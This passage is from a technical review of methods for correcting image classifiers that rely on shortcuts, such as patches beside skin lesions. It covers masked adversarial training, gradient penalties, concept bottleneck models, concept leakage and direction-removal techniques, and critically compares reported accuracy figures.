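4. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label. If it is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts.
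5. For each marked part, make $c$ copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept.
6. Add the example and its copies to the training data, retrain, and start again.

If a user marks two parts and $c$ is 3, the program adds six copies. It can fill a marked part with random values, switch it to an alternative value, or replace it with the same part of other training examples from the same class. The last option fails when a shortcut matches the label perfectly, because every other example of the class has the same cue and the copies still contain it.

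To see why the copies work, suppose a linear classifier's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the user has marked $x_2$ as irrelevant. Two copies of an example have the same $x_1$ but different values $a$ and $b$ for $x_2$. If training makes the classifier give both copies the same score, then $w_2(a-b)=0$, so $w_2$ must be zero. Training on the copies thus approximates a rule against using $x_2$. It doesn't need the model's gradients, so it works with any kind of model.

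The main test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Grey squares were added to the corners of the pictures, as in the decoy digits. Without corrections, a small network classified 48.2% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82.1%, three copies to 85.1% and five to 85.8%. The gradient penalty reached 85.3%. Most of the gain came from the first copy, which is convenient because adding five makes the training set six times as large.

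In a second test, two rules fitted all the labels equally well, and simulated corrections favoured one of them. The corrections clearly moved one linear classifier, which tends to use few features, towards that rule. They had little effect on another, which tends to spread its weights over many features. So altered copies may fail if nothing strongly pushes the model to drop the feature they vary.

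The simulated corrections in these experiments marked every irrelevant part without error. The only human participants were 17 students, who answered questions about whether they trusted a model but made no corrections.

### When only one class has the shortcut

This approach can fail on the skin archive because patches appear only next to harmless lesions, so all the altered copies show harmless lesions too. A neural network can learn to answer "harmless" if a photograph contains a patch or if the lesion looks harmless. It could be right about every original photograph and every copy, yet still call a cancer harmless if there were a patch beside it. The linear classifier above could not learn such a rule.

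To rule it out, the training data need pictures of cancers with patches. A program could paste the patches in, much as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) does with backgrounds. In that method, a detector finds the object in each picture, and a generator fills the hole left by removing it. The program then pastes objects onto these completed backgrounds, choosing the type of background at random so that every class appears on every type. The method doesn't require hand-drawn masks, but it does need a label for the type of background in each picture, so someone has to know which types matter.

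### Training against the worst change

Random changes may miss the ones that would fool the network. Heo and colleagues therefore train against the worst change inside the mask:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\, \ell\big(f(x_n),\,y_n\big) \;+\; \alpha \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \delta\odot m_n),\,y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $y_n$ is the correct label of input $x_n$. The mask $m_n$ is 1 where the expert marked something irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying the change $\delta$ by it pixel by pixel ($\odot$) limits the change to the marked pixels. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the altered input counts, and $\kappa$ limits the change to each pixel.

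This is adversarial training confined to the mask. The main difference is that $\kappa$ can be large. Standard adversarial training needs changes too small to alter what the picture shows, but changes to an irrelevant region can be plainly visible. Small changes barely help here. On a version of the decoy digits, ordinary training gave 10.5% accuracy on the worst digit, training against changes of up to 0.1 gave 13.6%, and training against changes of up to 3 gave 51.4%.

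Finding the exact worst change is too hard for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations.

The program adds several samples of random noise inside the mask and averages the losses. This is simple, but the samples may miss the changes that would harm the model's predictions.

The program runs seven steps of projected gradient descent, the search used in ordinary adversarial training, but changes only the masked pixels. This usually finds a change that raises the model's error much more than random noise does, though not necessarily the one that raises it most.

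**Interval bounds.** The program gives each masked pixel a range of values and works out, layer by layer, the range of outputs each unit of the network could produce. For example, if a unit computes $2a-b$, where $a$ is fixed at 1 and $b$ is a masked pixel between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 1 and 2. At the last layer, the program combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others, and trains the network on these scores. If the correct class still has the highest score, no permitted change inside the mask can alter the decision.

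Interval bounds are too pessimistic. Suppose two units both output $b$, which lies between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method bounds each output separately, so it allows for anything from −1 to 1. These errors build up over the layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for small networks.

On the skin photographs, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long, and training with projected gradient descent took 4.9 times as long.

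### What the gradient penalty misses

The penalty checks the network's sensitivity only at the training examples. Take the function

$$f(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

where $x$ is the strength of a shortcut. Its slope is zero at every whole number, but its value rises by 1 from each whole number to the next. If the training examples happen to lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the penalty is zero and the model still relies fully on the shortcut.

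Heo and colleagues generalise this in their first theorem, which concerns Gaussian process regression, a way of fitting curves in which the user can set how quickly the curve may vary. Even if the slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut still changes the output, and the change is larger when the curve may vary more quickly. The penalty therefore works only if the model is very smooth. In a neural network, developers can usually impose smoothness only on the whole model, for example with strong weight decay, which also makes the model less responsive to the features it should use.

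Training on altered inputs checks the model between the examples as well. The second theorem gives an upper limit on how much the shortcut can change the output:

$$|\text{change in output}| \le 2\,C\,r\,d_{\max}\,f_{\max}$$

Here $r$ describes how quickly the curve may vary, $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to the training data, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance along the shortcut from any input to one where the loss is already low, so it measures the gaps in the training. If training has kept the loss low for every value of the shortcut, both $C$ and the limit are zero. Developers can reduce $C$ by searching more thoroughly, while leaving the model free to vary elsewhere.

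The theorems explain the difference well, but they guarantee little about real networks because they concern a simpler kind of model and the proof of the first uses an approximation for inputs far from the training data. In a small test, a three-layer network with two input features behaved consistently with the theorems. With the penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was independent of the shortcut at each training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened it, and interval bounds gave a nearly straight boundary without weight decay.

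### Too many irrelevant features

Perturbation training has its own weakness when the mask is large. Heo and colleagues demonstrate it with a linear model that must predict a number $y$. Each of $D$ irrelevant features equals $y$ exactly in the training data. One useful feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives these weights:

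$$w_{\text{useful}} = \frac{K}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{each irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}$$

With $K = 10$ and 10 irrelevant features, the useful feature has a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. With 990 irrelevant features, its weight is 10/1,000, or 0.01, and the irrelevant features together have the other 0.99. Adding noise makes each irrelevant feature unreliable, but the noise cancels out when the model averages 990 of them, so their average predicts $y$ far better than the useful feature does.

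This result matters in practice because a patch or background contains thousands of pixels, but it covers only random noise. A worst-case search would move all 990 features in the same direction, so averaging would not help. Heo and colleagues argue that worst-case methods also work less well as the number of pixels grows, because the search gets harder.

The combined method adds the gradient penalty to the loss because the penalty doesn't depend on such a search. This compensates for the weaknesses of both methods, but training takes 3.5 times as long as usual with interval bounds and 7 times as long with projected gradient descent.

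### Results on digits, plants and skin lesions

Heo and colleagues made the decoy digits harder than the original version, on which every method did equally well. Half of each image is a decoy, and the two halves swap places at random. The decoy indicates the correct digit in the training images but a wrong one in the test images. The plant images are the sugar beet leaves that Schramowski and colleagues used, with the background replaced by an average colour for testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

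| Training | Decoy digits | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Gradient descent and penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

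The combination improved results greatly on the digits but made much less difference elsewhere. On the plants, adding the penalty to projected gradient descent lowered the score slightly, although the paper says that combined methods beat their components on every dataset. On the skin lesions, the results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the penalty) that the ranking is uncertain.

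For the digits, Heo and colleagues also chose the methods' settings using validation images in which the decoy was already misleading, an advantage that developers rarely have.

Sensitivity measurements may explain why the combination did so well on the digits. The network trained with the penalty had very low sensitivity to both the decoy and the digit, with a decoy-to-digit ratio of 0.26. With interval bounds, the ratio was only 0.05, but the absolute sensitivity to the decoy was thousands of times higher. The combined network had both a low ratio and a low absolute sensitivity to the decoy.

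### The cost in missed cancers

Worst-group accuracy rose on the skin lesions, but accuracy on cancers fell.

| Training | Harmless, no patch | Cancers | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Gradient descent and penalty | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

With the best combination, the network missed about 30 cancers in 100 instead of 20. Some of this increase is expected, because removing the shortcut reduces both the number of cancers found and the number of false alarms. No cancer in the archive has a patch, so a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer finds more cancers and raises more false alarms.

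The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how well each network distinguishes harmless lesions from cancers in images without a patch. It rises by only about two points, well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy therefore comes from raising fewer false alarms but missing more cancers. A clinic could make much the same tradeoff with the ordinary network by changing the score at which the network reports a cancer, but most clinics would rather accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

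In another test, Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in harmless photographs. Accuracy on these fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with projected gradient descent, from 98.5% to 81.6% for interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for interval bounds with the penalty. Evidently, all three networks still relied on the patch, or its absence disrupted their predictions. The paper gives no figure for ordinary training, so we can't tell how much the methods had helped. The researchers also didn't test photographs of cancers with patches pasted next to them, which would expose the "patch or harmless-looking lesion" rule.

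### How much the masks contribute

Two of the researchers behind this work later found a problem with the comparison. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) varied the share of training images that had masks. For the older methods, including the gradient penalty and its combination with interval bounds, this did not change worst-group accuracy on decoy digits, but altering the weight decay did. They suspect that weight decay caused much of the earlier success, or was at least necessary for it. This also weakens the claim that perturbation training removes the need for smoothing. Masks mattered somewhat more on a harder dataset of skin images with artificial patches.

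Their own method penalises the network's largest gradient within a set distance of the training image, changing only the pixels inside the mask. The original penalty uses only the gradient at the training image itself. The function $f$ above has a slope of 0 at whole numbers but 2 halfway between them, so the new penalty would detect the slope that the original misses. Like Heo and colleagues, they approximate the maximum with random samples, an adversarial attack or interval bounds. The table shows their worst-group accuracies, using interval bounds for the new penalty.

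| Training | Decoy digits | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 88.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| New penalty | 94.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

The decoys here are small corner patches, as in the original test, and the plain gradient penalty comes within three points of the older combination. Much of the combination's large lead in the earlier results was therefore due to the half-image decoys. The new penalty reached 78.2% on the skin lesions when it used random samples instead of interval bounds. The version with interval bounds lost accuracy rapidly on the artificial datasets when the researchers changed the size of the network, so it may need careful tuning for each network.

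Ghitu and colleagues also tested bad masks. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they suppressed features the network should use, while masks that were too small did hardly any. An expert who is unsure where an irrelevant region ends is therefore safer outlining it too tightly than too loosely. The new method also kept working when only a fifth of the training images had masks, so experts probably use their time better by masking fewer images carefully than by masking all of them hastily.

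### The 2026 comparison on gender classification

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compared caipi, the gradient penalty and a hybrid of the two. The study used 1,830 COCO photographs with one person in the foreground, half labelled male and half female, and treated everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. For caipi, the program made copies of photographs in which it inverted the background's colours or distorted the background in other ways, and kept the original labels. The hybrid trained on these copies and added the penalty. Each round of correction used five photographs, with COCO's outlines in place of a user's marks.

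The table shows selected results. Overlap measures how well the heatmap matches the person's outline, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.58% | 0.316 |
| caipi, most accurate version | 75.42% | 0.343 |
| caipi, highest overlap | 66.10% | 0.502 |
| Gradient penalty, most accurate version | 72.35% | 0.356 |
| Hybrid, most accurate version | 74.85% | 0.463 |

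Only two of the 22 corrected versions were more accurate than ordinary training. The better one led by 0.84 percentage points, or about two photographs in a test set of 257. The lead may be only one photograph, because the accuracies given for caipi and ordinary training correspond to whole numbers of photographs in a test set of 118, but not in one of 257. With 22 attempts, a lead this small could easily be luck.

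The heatmaps improved far more than the accuracy, especially when the researchers gave corrections for photographs that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. For caipi with five copies, the overlap was 0.502 with confident photographs and 0.229 with uncertain ones, which fits the concern that choosing uncertain cases overlooks shortcuts. The study had no test photographs with missing or reversed background cues, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods improved shift robustness. Better-looking heatmaps are weak evidence that the network behaves differently, a problem that *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines.

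Satriani and colleagues also report that errors were distributed more fairly between women and men. Women accounted for 53.8% of the misclassified people with ordinary training and 52.0% with the caipi version that had the highest overlap. But that version made about a third more errors overall, so it misclassified more women as well as more men. Clothing lies inside the person's outline, so a network that relies on stereotyped clothes could still do so after this training.

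### Attacks outside the mask

A network that resists every change inside the mask may still be easy to attack, because an attacker can alter the rest of the picture. Heo and colleagues say their aim is to avoid shortcuts, not to resist adversarial attacks. In the earlier two-input example, removing a strong shortcut made the classifier easier to attack.

In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested on real images whether training against changes inside a mask also protects the rest of the picture. They trained networks against worst-case changes to the background, defined as everything except the middle of the picture. On CIFAR-10, this cut the loss under background attacks from 2.96 to 0.23. Under attacks on the whole picture, the loss fell only from 54.00 to 45.37, whereas ordinary adversarial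 training reduced it to 2.34.

On handwritten digits, however, training against background changes also protected against whole-image attacks, reducing the loss from 68.19 to 0.55. This is probably because the digits are nearly pure black and white, so a network can resist these attacks by rounding grey values to black or white. A filter that learns to do this at the edge of the picture also works in the middle. There is no such easy defence for photographs, so the decoy-digit experiments are a poor guide to how mask training affects robustness to attacks in general.

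Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, went further and blacked out the background completely in both training and testing. The attacker could change only the object, by up to 8/255 per colour value. The background therefore had no influence on the network, which is the best result mask training could achieve.

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack |
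|---|---|---|
| *Everyday objects* | | |
| Ordinary, whole picture | 79.5% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary, object only | 81.6% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, whole picture | 61.5% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial, object only | 72.9% | 53.6% |
| *Road signs* | | |
| Ordinary, whole picture | 98.0% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary, object only | 98.0% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial, whole picture | 89.5% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial, object only | 91.2% | 64.6% |

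For everyday objects, removing the background gave a network almost no protection against attacks unless the network was also adversarially trained. It helped more with road signs, perhaps because the visible part covered only about a quarter of the picture and left the attacker fewer pixels to change. With adversarial training, removing the background helped in both cases and recovered some of the accuracy on unaltered pictures that is lost through this training. But these gains depend on having perfect masks at test time and an attacker who cannot alter the background or interfere with the masking, so Vaishnavi and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound.

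In *Top-GAP*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) limit the number of locations a network can use in its final feature map, which reduces the influence of the background without masks. They report more than 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255, without adversarial training and with no loss of ordinary accuracy. That would be remarkable, because robust models usually lose several points of ordinary accuracy. However, the 50% figure comes from a 20-step gradient attack, which is generally weaker than AutoAttack.

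The obvious way to protect the whole picture is to allow large changes inside the mask and imperceptible ones everywhere else:

$$|\delta_i| \le \kappa \ \text{ inside the mask}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ outside it}$$

Heo and colleagues did not try training against the worst change within these limits, which would target both kinds of robustness at once. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a network rely more on shortcuts, and the mask might also correct this side effect.

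Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two aims differently in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. They note that networks trained only to have better explanations remain vulnerable to attack. Their method attacks the whole picture during training and requires both the prediction and the Grad-CAM heatmap to stay the same. A separate loss term trains the heatmap to match a mask of the relevant region. They report 37% better accuracy under attack than competing methods, with 16% more training time. Removing any one term worsened either the robustness or the explanations, so the mask may have improved only the explanations.

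## Correcting concepts and internal features

A mask shows a model which part of a photograph to ignore, but it can't express an objection such as "this lesion has an irregular border, and the model missed it". An expert can make that objection if the model identifies named concepts before making its decision. She can correct a concept for one case, which changes only that decision. Developers can also make a lasting correction by changing how the model detects or uses a concept in every case.

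### From named concepts to a decision

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first predicts a list of concepts from the input, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) show how to turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training on examples labelled with both concepts and answers. The first part of the network predicts the concepts, and the second predicts the answer from them. Developers can train the two parts separately, or together by minimising the answer error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error.

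The model loses little accuracy from the bottleneck if the concepts are good. On knee X-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, the jointly trained model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts, it misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

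*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correction. The paper's model uses six concepts to distinguish two similar sparrows, Le Conte's and Savannah. In one photograph, it fails to detect a striped chest and predicts the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the prediction changes to the correct species.

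The second part of this model is a logistic regression, so the effect of a correction is easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented weights, that a striped chest adds 2 to the score for "Savannah" and a warm-coloured eyebrow subtracts 1. If the model detects only the eyebrow, the score is −1, giving a probability of 27%. Marking the stripes as present raises the score to +1 and the probability to 73%. The correction affects only this prediction, so the model may miss the stripes on the next sparrow too.

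The bottleneck may also make a model rely less on shortcuts before anyone corrects it. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and no single background predicts it well. The bottleneck model was more robust to the shift, though 48.2% is still more than twice the error on normal photographs. Koh and colleagues warn that the gain depends on the choice of concepts. Their experiments did not include an attacker.

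### Gains from corrections

Most published gains come from simulated corrections. Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts on the knee X-rays with the values recorded in the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They call the similar results on birds optimistic because the simulation assumes experts never misidentify a concept.

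*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses labels in a similar way, raising the score of every concept that the labels list as present. On the bird photographs, this corrected 60.7% of the model's mistakes but also changed 9.9% of its correct answers. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies a picture from a written caption. The experimenters added to each caption the concept that ranked highest for the correct class. They needed the answer to choose that concept, so the gain of 12 to 14 points is closer to the effect of a good hint than of an expert's correction. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* reports better skin-lesion diagnoses on every dataset it tested, but a program replaced all the concept values with the correct ones, and a busy clinician is unlikely to do that.

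Bogani and colleagues tested 705 lay people recruited online. Each classified ten photographs of sparrows or ten emails, some of which were fraudulent. The model classified eight of the ten correctly. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, with help from a model that was correct on seven of them.

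| Task | Source of corrections | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*) | Labels | 81.7% | 87.1% |
| 200 bird species (same model type) | Labels | 76.5% | 83.2% |
| Two sparrows (Bogani and colleagues) | Lay users | 79% | 88% |
| Emails (same study) | Lay users | 83% | 82% |
| Skin lesions (Furby and colleagues) | Dermatology clinicians | 78.0% | 78.6% |

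The first two rows show the model's accuracy on the same images before and after correction. The other rows show the accuracy of people's final answers. They compare cases in which people made a correction with cases in which they didn't, except for the clinicians, where they compare people who made corrections with people who made none. So the nine-point difference for the sparrows may partly reflect who chose to make corrections, or which photographs they chose to make them on.

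For the sparrows, it is fairer to compare the groups to which Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned people. People with no help were right 73% of the time, those who saw only the model's answer 79%, those who also saw its concepts 82%, and those who could change the concepts 83%. The last three groups don't differ significantly, and the model alone would have scored 80%. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only the answer, but they may simply have been keener.

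People were more likely to correct a concept when the model had got it wrong. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, where some concepts were vaguer, such as "time pressure", they changed 22% and 9%, and the corrections brought no benefit. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be easy to identify and that the task should be one where users are unsure of their own answers.

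The clinicians' result is more discouraging. Seven of the 12 clinicians made a total of 93 changes to concepts, and these generally made the concepts more accurate. But the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve, and only 14 of the changes altered the diagnosis at all. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights the concepts differently than a dermatologist would. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't confirm the large gains from simulations.

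*A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that distinguishes three kinds of eye tumour. GPT-4 extracted the model's concepts from medical reports, and two senior ophthalmologists removed five and added twelve. Six junior doctors raised their accuracy from 51.9% to 65.5% when they could see the concepts and adjust the concepts' scores, while two senior doctors stayed at 91.4%. The study doesn't separate the effect of adjusting the scores from the effect of seeing the concepts. Even with the model's help, the juniors' F1 score, which combines the share of tumours found with the share of diagnoses that are right, was 54.7%, far below the model's own 91.0%.

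None of these studies tested whether corrections help against attacks, but they might. If an attacker makes imperceptible changes to an image that stop the model detecting stripes, the expert can still see the stripes and switch the concept back on. This would work only if she checked every concept the attacker had changed and the model's decision depended only on the concepts.

### When a concept carries hidden information

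In practice, decisions often depend on information other than the named concepts. A concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, not a yes or no, and a jointly trained model can use the exact number to pass on information unrelated to the named concept. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the answer. The second kind occurs when a predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.

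*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) names an incomplete list of concepts as one cause. Suppose an arthritis model has a concept for bone spurs but none for a narrowed joint space. Joint training might give the spur concept a value of 0.6 when a spur appears with a normal joint space and 0.9 when it appears with a narrowed one. If the predicted grade is three times this value, the two cases get grades of 1.8 and 2.7. If a radiologist sees the spur in the first case and correctly sets the concept to 1, the predicted grade rises to 3, which is further from the true grade.

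In a similar case, Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in joint training, and replacing predicted concepts with true ones then slightly increased the error on knee X-rays. Training the two parts separately avoids this problem because the second part learns from true concepts, but that model was slightly less accurate when nobody corrected it.

Leakage can also be useful, because a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts can be much less accurate. Some developers therefore add a side channel for whatever the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that this can be harmless under two conditions. The side channel must hold all the useful information that the concepts lack, and the information about each named concept must stay in that concept's own value. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign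 Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can still increase the average error by any chosen amount, even when the second condition is met exactly and the first as closely as one likes. The correction changes the concept but not the side channel, and the second part of the model may handle that new combination badly.

Verghese and colleagues are particularly concerned with partial corrections. An expert faced with a hundred concepts will check three or four, so it matters little that the model would improve if she fixed all hundred. Write $\mathcal R_S$ for the model's average error after an expert has corrected the set of concepts $S$. They want one more correction never to increase it:

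$$\mathcal R_{S\cup\{i\}} \le \mathcal R_S \quad\text{for every set } S \text{ and every further concept } i$$

Their training method penalises violations of this rule. They report that combining it with training on fully corrected concepts makes harmful corrections substantially rarer and smaller without lowering accuracy. Developers who want experts to correct concepts probably need to train their models this way, or at least measure how often a correct change makes the answer worse.

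### Rejecting a decision when its reasons don't match

Concepts can also help to catch a bad decision when no expert is available to correct it. Nanda, Ali and colleagues, in *Unifying model explainability and robustness via reasoning labels*, trained a network to predict both a class and a set of reasons for it. For a bird these include "wings", "feather" and "eggs". The network predicts the two separately from the same internal layers, whereas a bottleneck model derives the answer from the concepts. A program accepts the prediction only if the reasons fit the class:

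$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\mathbf 1\big[\hat r_i = r_i(\hat y)\big] \ge t$$

$R$ is the number of possible reasons, $\hat r_i$ is 1 if the network predicts reason $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $r_i(\hat y)$ is the value expected for the predicted class. The sum counts the matches. With the threshold $t$ set to 1, a single mismatch is enough to reject the prediction.

The reasons in the experiment came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, not from an expert. ConceptNet supplied either 20 or 60 reasons for each class in CIFAR-10. Nanda and colleagues suggest that an expert could supply them for a specialised task, for example "broken welding" for a defective part.

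They then attacked the network with a single-step method that changes each image to make the network predict the wrong class. The check rejected over 95% of the altered images and accepted the great majority of the originals. This is one of the few results in this area directly about adversarial robustness, but the test was too easy because the attack targeted only the class and did not try to change the reasons. Nanda and colleagues expect changing both to be harder, since turning a cat into a truck means switching off up to 20 reasons and switching on up to 20 others, but they leave this to future work.

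Fooling both outputs may not be much harder than fooling one. In this set-up, every picture of a cat has the same reasons, so the reasons contain no information beyond the class. An attacker who makes the shared layers respond as they do to a truck would probably change both outputs together. Reasons that differ from one picture to the next, as a pathologist's notes do, might be a better safeguard. The check also offers little protection from shortcuts, because if the network has learned to infer both "harmless" and its usual reasons from a coloured patch, the two will match.

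### Fraud analysts as teachers

Developers have to change the model to make a correction last. Teso and colleagues point out that a concept-based model can detect a concept badly or give it the wrong weight in the decision, and a person can give feedback on either error.

JOEL uses the first kind of feedback. Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, built it at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. JOEL is a neural network that predicts concepts such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history" for each payment, and its final layer turns them into a fraud decision. Few payments had concept labels, so the developers linked an older system's rules to the concepts to label 9.3 million payments automatically. For example, if a rule found that a customer had tried several different cards in a week, the payment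 received the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".

Three of the company's fraud analysts then reviewed 1,561 payments and marked the concepts that applied to each. Balayan and colleagues used 1,000 of these payments to retrain the network and choose its settings, and tested it on the other 561. They measured how well it predicted each concept by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a payment with the concept above one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The average AUC rose from 0.5393 to 0.6125, a relative increase that the paper reports as a 13.57% improvement.

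So the explanations went from barely better than guessing to somewhat better. The gain was very uneven. "Suspicious items" rose from 0.29 to 0.71, which accounts for more than half of the total gain, while four of the 12 concepts got worse. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts meant different things by the same concept. The reported averages don't quite match the figures for the individual concepts, which average 0.533 before teaching and 0.597 after, a relative gain of about 12%.

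The paper doesn't show that fraud decisions improved. Before the analysts' feedback, the selected network caught 22.8% of fraudulent payments while wrongly flagging 3% of legitimate ones. The paper doesn't report this figure after the feedback, although its conclusion mentions gains in "predictive accuracy". The researchers also didn't test attacks, which would have been useful because fraudsters deliberately change their behaviour to escape detection.

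The analysts were specialists, which is rare in this literature, but they were still not reliable. In a preliminary test without explanations, their accuracy ranged from 0.597 to 0.636. Balayan and colleagues suggest keeping only feedback that several analysts agree on.

### Removing a direction from the network

Most networks have no layer of named concepts, but they often represent a coloured patch as a direction in one of their internal layers. If a layer has 512 units, its response to a photograph is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Adding a patch to the photograph moves that point. If the point moves in roughly the same direction for every photograph, developers can find that direction and cancel it.

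Christopher Anders and colleagues developed a family of methods for this called class artifact compensation (ClArC), where an artifact is a shortcut like the patch. A program records the network's responses to photographs with and without the patch. It finds the direction $v$ that separates the two groups of responses, either by training a linear classifier or by subtracting one group's average from the other's. Developers then have two main options.

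They can project the direction out. If $h$ is the network's response to a photograph, $m$ is the average response to photographs without the patch, and $v$ has length 1, the program replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \big((h-m)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Every photograph then looks equally patch-free to the layers that follow, and the network needs no retraining.

The other option is to retrain the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction:

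$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\left(v\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is the network's score for a class. This applies the idea behind the penalty of Ross and colleagues to a direction instead of a set of pixels. It can therefore handle a shortcut that no mask could isolate because it has no fixed location, such as a tint or the strength of a stain. It also needs far fewer judgements than masks do and, unlike counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't require a program that generates realistic images.

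The result depends on finding the right direction. Suppose a layer has only two units, one that responds to an irregular border and one that responds to a patch. The patch direction is then (0, 1). But photographs with patches may also tend to show smoother lesions, so subtracting the average response to photographs without patches from the average response to those with them could give the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction turns the border signal (1, 0) into (0.64, 0.48) and the patch signal (0, 1) into (0.48, 0.36). This shortens the border signal by a fifth and leaves three-fifths of the patch signal. Pasting a patch into a photograph and comparing the network's responses before and after gives a cleaner direction, because the lesion stays the same.

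In Anders and colleagues' work, a program groups similar heatmaps, and machine learning researchers rather than dermatologists decide which groups show an artifact. The usual tests add the artifact to images or remove it, which measures robustness to distribution shift but not to imperceptible attacks.

### Features that nobody had to name in advance

Someone must already suspect a shortcut before a program can look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates without any such suspicion. It is a small second network, trained to rewrite the first network's internal response $h$ as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

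$$\min\; \lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_l |z_l|$$

The list $z$ contains the strength of each feature, and each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most strengths towards zero. A feature that is active only on a few kinds of input is easier to understand than a unit that responds to many unrelated things. People name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. A program can remove feature $l$ by subtracting $z_l$ times that feature's direction from $h$.

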